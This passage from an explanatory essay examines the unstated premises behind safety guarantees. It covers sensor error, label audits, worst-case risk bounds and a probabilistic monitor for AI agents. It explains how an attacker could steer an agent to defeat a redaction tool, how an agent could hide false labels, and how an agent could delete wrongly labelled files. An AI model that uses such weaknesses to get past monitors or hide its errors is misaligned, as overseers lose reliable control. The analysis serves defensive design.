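Both methods depend on sensors, and comparing readings with each other cannot reveal an error that is the same in all of them. Suppose the sensor in the water tank always reads half a litre too low. When the tank holds 9.9 litres, the sensor reads 9.4, so the controller may let in 0.3 litres per second. Two seconds later the sensor reads 10.0, exactly as the model predicts, so the monitor detects no problem. But the tank now holds 10.5 litres and has overflowed.

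If the designer knows that the sensor may be wrong by up to *u*, she can tighten the rule to

f ≤ (m − reading − u)/ε

With *u* at 0.5, the highest permitted flow is 0.05, and the tank ends at exactly 10 litres. The tank is safe if the sensor's error never exceeds *u*, which somebody has to establish by measuring the level another way. Mitsch and Platzer build tolerances like *u* into the models they verify.

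Designers often leave such premises unstated. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers about controlling, verifying and monitoring physical systems. Sensing and perception accounted for only 8.5% of the subject labels given to these assumptions, against 53.8% for modelling. Some papers may have included sensing in a larger model, so 8.5% could understate the attention it gets. Li and colleagues also found that researchers rarely state assumptions in a testable form.

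Monitoring software has the same weakness. According to *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026), most tools that monitor streams of sensor data do not explicitly account for measurement errors, so they may give verdicts with false confidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a monitor is valid only if physical states are correctly translated into the symbols it reads. For example, if a neural network interprets the sensor data and classifies a pedestrian as a shadow, the monitor will not apply its rule about pedestrians.

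*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends recording five things for every monitored condition: the assumption, the signal that tests it and how often that signal updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has to resolve the problem. The deadline is easy to forget, but even a correct alarm doesn't help if it arrives after the deadline.

### Measurements and samples before deployment

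An operator can also test premises before giving an agent any power. The test kit by Fonseca and colleagues does this for interface code. For hardware, engineers can compare a formal model with a real chip, though the tests of RockSalt's processor model showed that this can miss an error in a rarely used instruction. In a rowhammer test, a flipped bit shows that the premise about memory is false, but a clean result shows only that the pattern of memory accesses tested flipped no bits during the test.

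Labels are easier to audit because an operator can draw a random sample. Suppose she checks 300 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At *p* = 1%, that is 4.9%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the labels are wrong. For *N* correct labels and no mistakes, the upper limit is

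1 − 0.05^(1/N)

or roughly 3/*N*. Getting the limit down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 checks. If one of the 300 labels is wrong, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, recommend the general version of this calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, for estimating how often a tool such as a redaction program fails.

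The limit applies to labels on average, and the labels that matter most may be wrong more often. Suppose a disk holds 10,000 files, 20 of them are irreplaceable, and those 20 are the only ones with the wrong label. Only 0.2% of the labels are wrong, and a random sample of 300 has a 54% chance of including none of them. The audit would then find no errors and correctly conclude that few labels are wrong, but the agent could still delete every irreplaceable file. Checking those 20 labels by hand would take far less work than checking 300, but the operator would need to know which files are irreplaceable, and the labels were supposed to provide that information. She could look for other signs, such as files that somebody opened recently or that have no backup.

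It also helps to sample specifically from the labels that permit an action. On the disk with 2,000 files marked "temporary", 100 of them wrongly, a random sample of 300 from all 10,000 files would contain about three of those mistakes. A sample of 300 from only the files marked "temporary" would contain about 15.

The checker must also be able to recognise a mistake. If she notices only half of the wrong labels, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 2% instead of 1%. She also needs a source other than the one that produced the label. The reviewers before the Belgrade bombing missed the error because they compared two copies of the same wrong coordinates. An audit also becomes outdated when labels change. For example, the student's clean-up script could mark a whole folder "temporary" the night after the auditor finished.

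The same arithmetic applies to brake tests. If a car decelerates by at least 4 m/s² in all 59 test stops on wet roads, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that it will do so in at least 95% of such stops. This holds only if the test stops resemble the ones drivers will make, including those with worn tyres or on oily roads.

### What do probabilities add?

Suppose a safety claim needs five premises, each of which holds with probability 0.99. The chance that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so

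P(all five hold) ≥ 1 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.95

This is true however the failures are related:

| How the failures are related | Chance that all five premises hold |
|---|---|
| No two ever happen together | 0.950 |
| They are independent | 0.951 |
| They always happen together | 0.990 |

Assuming independence therefore makes little difference for a short list of reliable premises. The guaranteed figure becomes useless when the list is long. With 100 such premises it is zero, while assuming independence would give 37%.

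Solko-Breslin and colleagues built a monitor for AI agents that uses worst-case calculations of this kind. In their example, an agent redacts one file, merges it with a second and sends the result to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the redaction fails with probability 0.1, and the second file is sensitive with probability 0.2. The result is sensitive if the first file is sensitive and its redaction fails, or if the second file is sensitive.

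| | Independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The first file is sensitive and the redaction fails | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 |
| The merged file is sensitive | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |

In the worst case, the redaction fails only when the first file is sensitive, and never when the second one is. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would send the file under the first calculation and block it under the second.

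An exact worst-case calculation has to consider every combination of facts being true or false, and each extra fact doubles the number of combinations. The monitor therefore uses an approximation that may overstate the risk but never understates it. On 197 sequences of shell commands, with a risk limit of 50%, it blocked everything that the exact calculation would have blocked and nothing else. A simulation that assumed independence missed about 30% of those cases. The monitor took 0.2 seconds on average.

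This is good evidence that the approximation is accurate, but we can learn little from it about real leaks. The researchers generated the probabilities at random, left out the more complicated sequences, and used the same probabilities for both the approximation and the exact calculation. They also warn that in long runs the worst-case risk can approach 100% even if every starting probability is small. The monitor would then have to block nearly everything or keep asking the user, who may stop reading the requests.

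### Why does an adversary spoil the average?

The monitor also depends on the premise that an attacker cannot invalidate the probabilities. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume this and leave testing it to others. They suggest it could hold either because the tools receive input only from trusted sources or because the tools resist the changes an attacker could make. Restricting input to trusted sources would rule out many ordinary tasks, since agents often handle documents from strangers.

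Suppose a redaction tool misses card numbers in 1% of a company's documents, and every miss is a number written out in words. An attacker who discovers this pattern can get an employee's agent to write every card number in words, and the tool will then fail every time. The 1% rate is still correct for the documents people normally write, but it doesn't apply to the ones the attacker causes the agent to write.

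The figure of 0.95 for five premises has the same weakness. It might mean that all five hold on at least 950 of 1,000 installations. An attacker who can examine all 1,000 will attack one where a premise fails. On a single machine, he needs only one premise that is false or that he can make false. Even an attacker who can only try at random benefits from repetition, because 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, have a 63% chance of at least one success.

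A probability remains useful against an attacker if he can neither influence nor predict the event. One example is the chance of guessing a random key. Another is an auditor's random choice of labels to check, because an agent hiding a few false labels would not know which ones she will pick. An attacker can influence or predict the failures of classifiers, people and clean-up scripts, so their measured failure rates don't hold against him, but they still help in deciding which honest mistakes to fix first.

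### Designs that need fewer premises

An operator who cannot establish a premise may be able to do without it, and setting detailed permissions for agents is one way to try. In a survey of more than 20 leaders and experts reported in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), such permissions ranked third in importance among the priorities for AI security, and formal verification ranked ninth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

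An operator can avoid some premises by giving the agent a narrow interface. If the agent can only look up orders and request refunds, the operator doesn't need a premise about what every shell command does. But a narrow interface also limits what the agent can do, so this one suits a refund agent but not a coding agent.

**A wrapper can get facts from a source the agent cannot write to.** If the refund tool looks up the order date itself, the shop no longer has to trust the date in the agent's request. But somebody has to build and maintain the connection, and refunds stop when the database is down. Some facts have no such source. If a customer writes that a vase arrived broken, the shop can't confirm it from its records.

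**Denying access when a file has no label** removes the premise that every file has one, but the chance of interrupting a task rises quickly with the number of files it needs. If 5% of files have no label and a task needs 20 files, the chance that all 20 have one is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the wrapper would interrupt nearly two thirds of such tasks. Staff might respond by giving every unlabelled file the same label, which would replace missing labels with wrong ones.

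**Independent layers.** If two layers each miss 1% of attacks independently, an attack gets past both with probability 0.01%. If they miss the same attacks, the probability is 1%, and the second layer adds nothing. Dependence therefore makes a hundredfold difference here, although it hardly mattered for the five premises. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of a redaction tool run twice on the same file, which will miss the same things both times. Layers from different suppliers, on different machines, are more likely to fail separately, but they cost more to run. Adding a layer can also increase false alarms. If each layer wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate requests, the two together may refuse up to 4%.

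The best remedy depends on the premise:

| Premise | Most promising remedy | Cost | What the operator still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has no way around the wrapper | Few actions, and a block on a separate network device | The agent can't do open-ended work | The device and its settings |
| Files are correctly labelled | Samples of the labels that permit actions, and checks of vital files by hand | Staff time, again and again | Her list of vital files |
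| The order date is true | A lookup in the shop's records | A connection to build and maintain | The records |
| The car can brake at 8 m/s² | A lower assumed figure, and a monitor for road grip | Longer distances, slower traffic | The grip sensor |
| The redaction tool works | A measured failure rate and a worst-case calculation | More blocked messages in long runs | That nobody exploits the tool's weaknesses |

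Sometimes the operator can leave a premise unchecked but reduce the harm done if it is false. Instead of deleting a file marked "temporary", the guard could move it to a bin for 30 days. The student whose recordings had the wrong label would then have a month to notice that they were missing. But she had asked the agent to free disk space, and files in a bin on the same disk would still take up space until the month was over.
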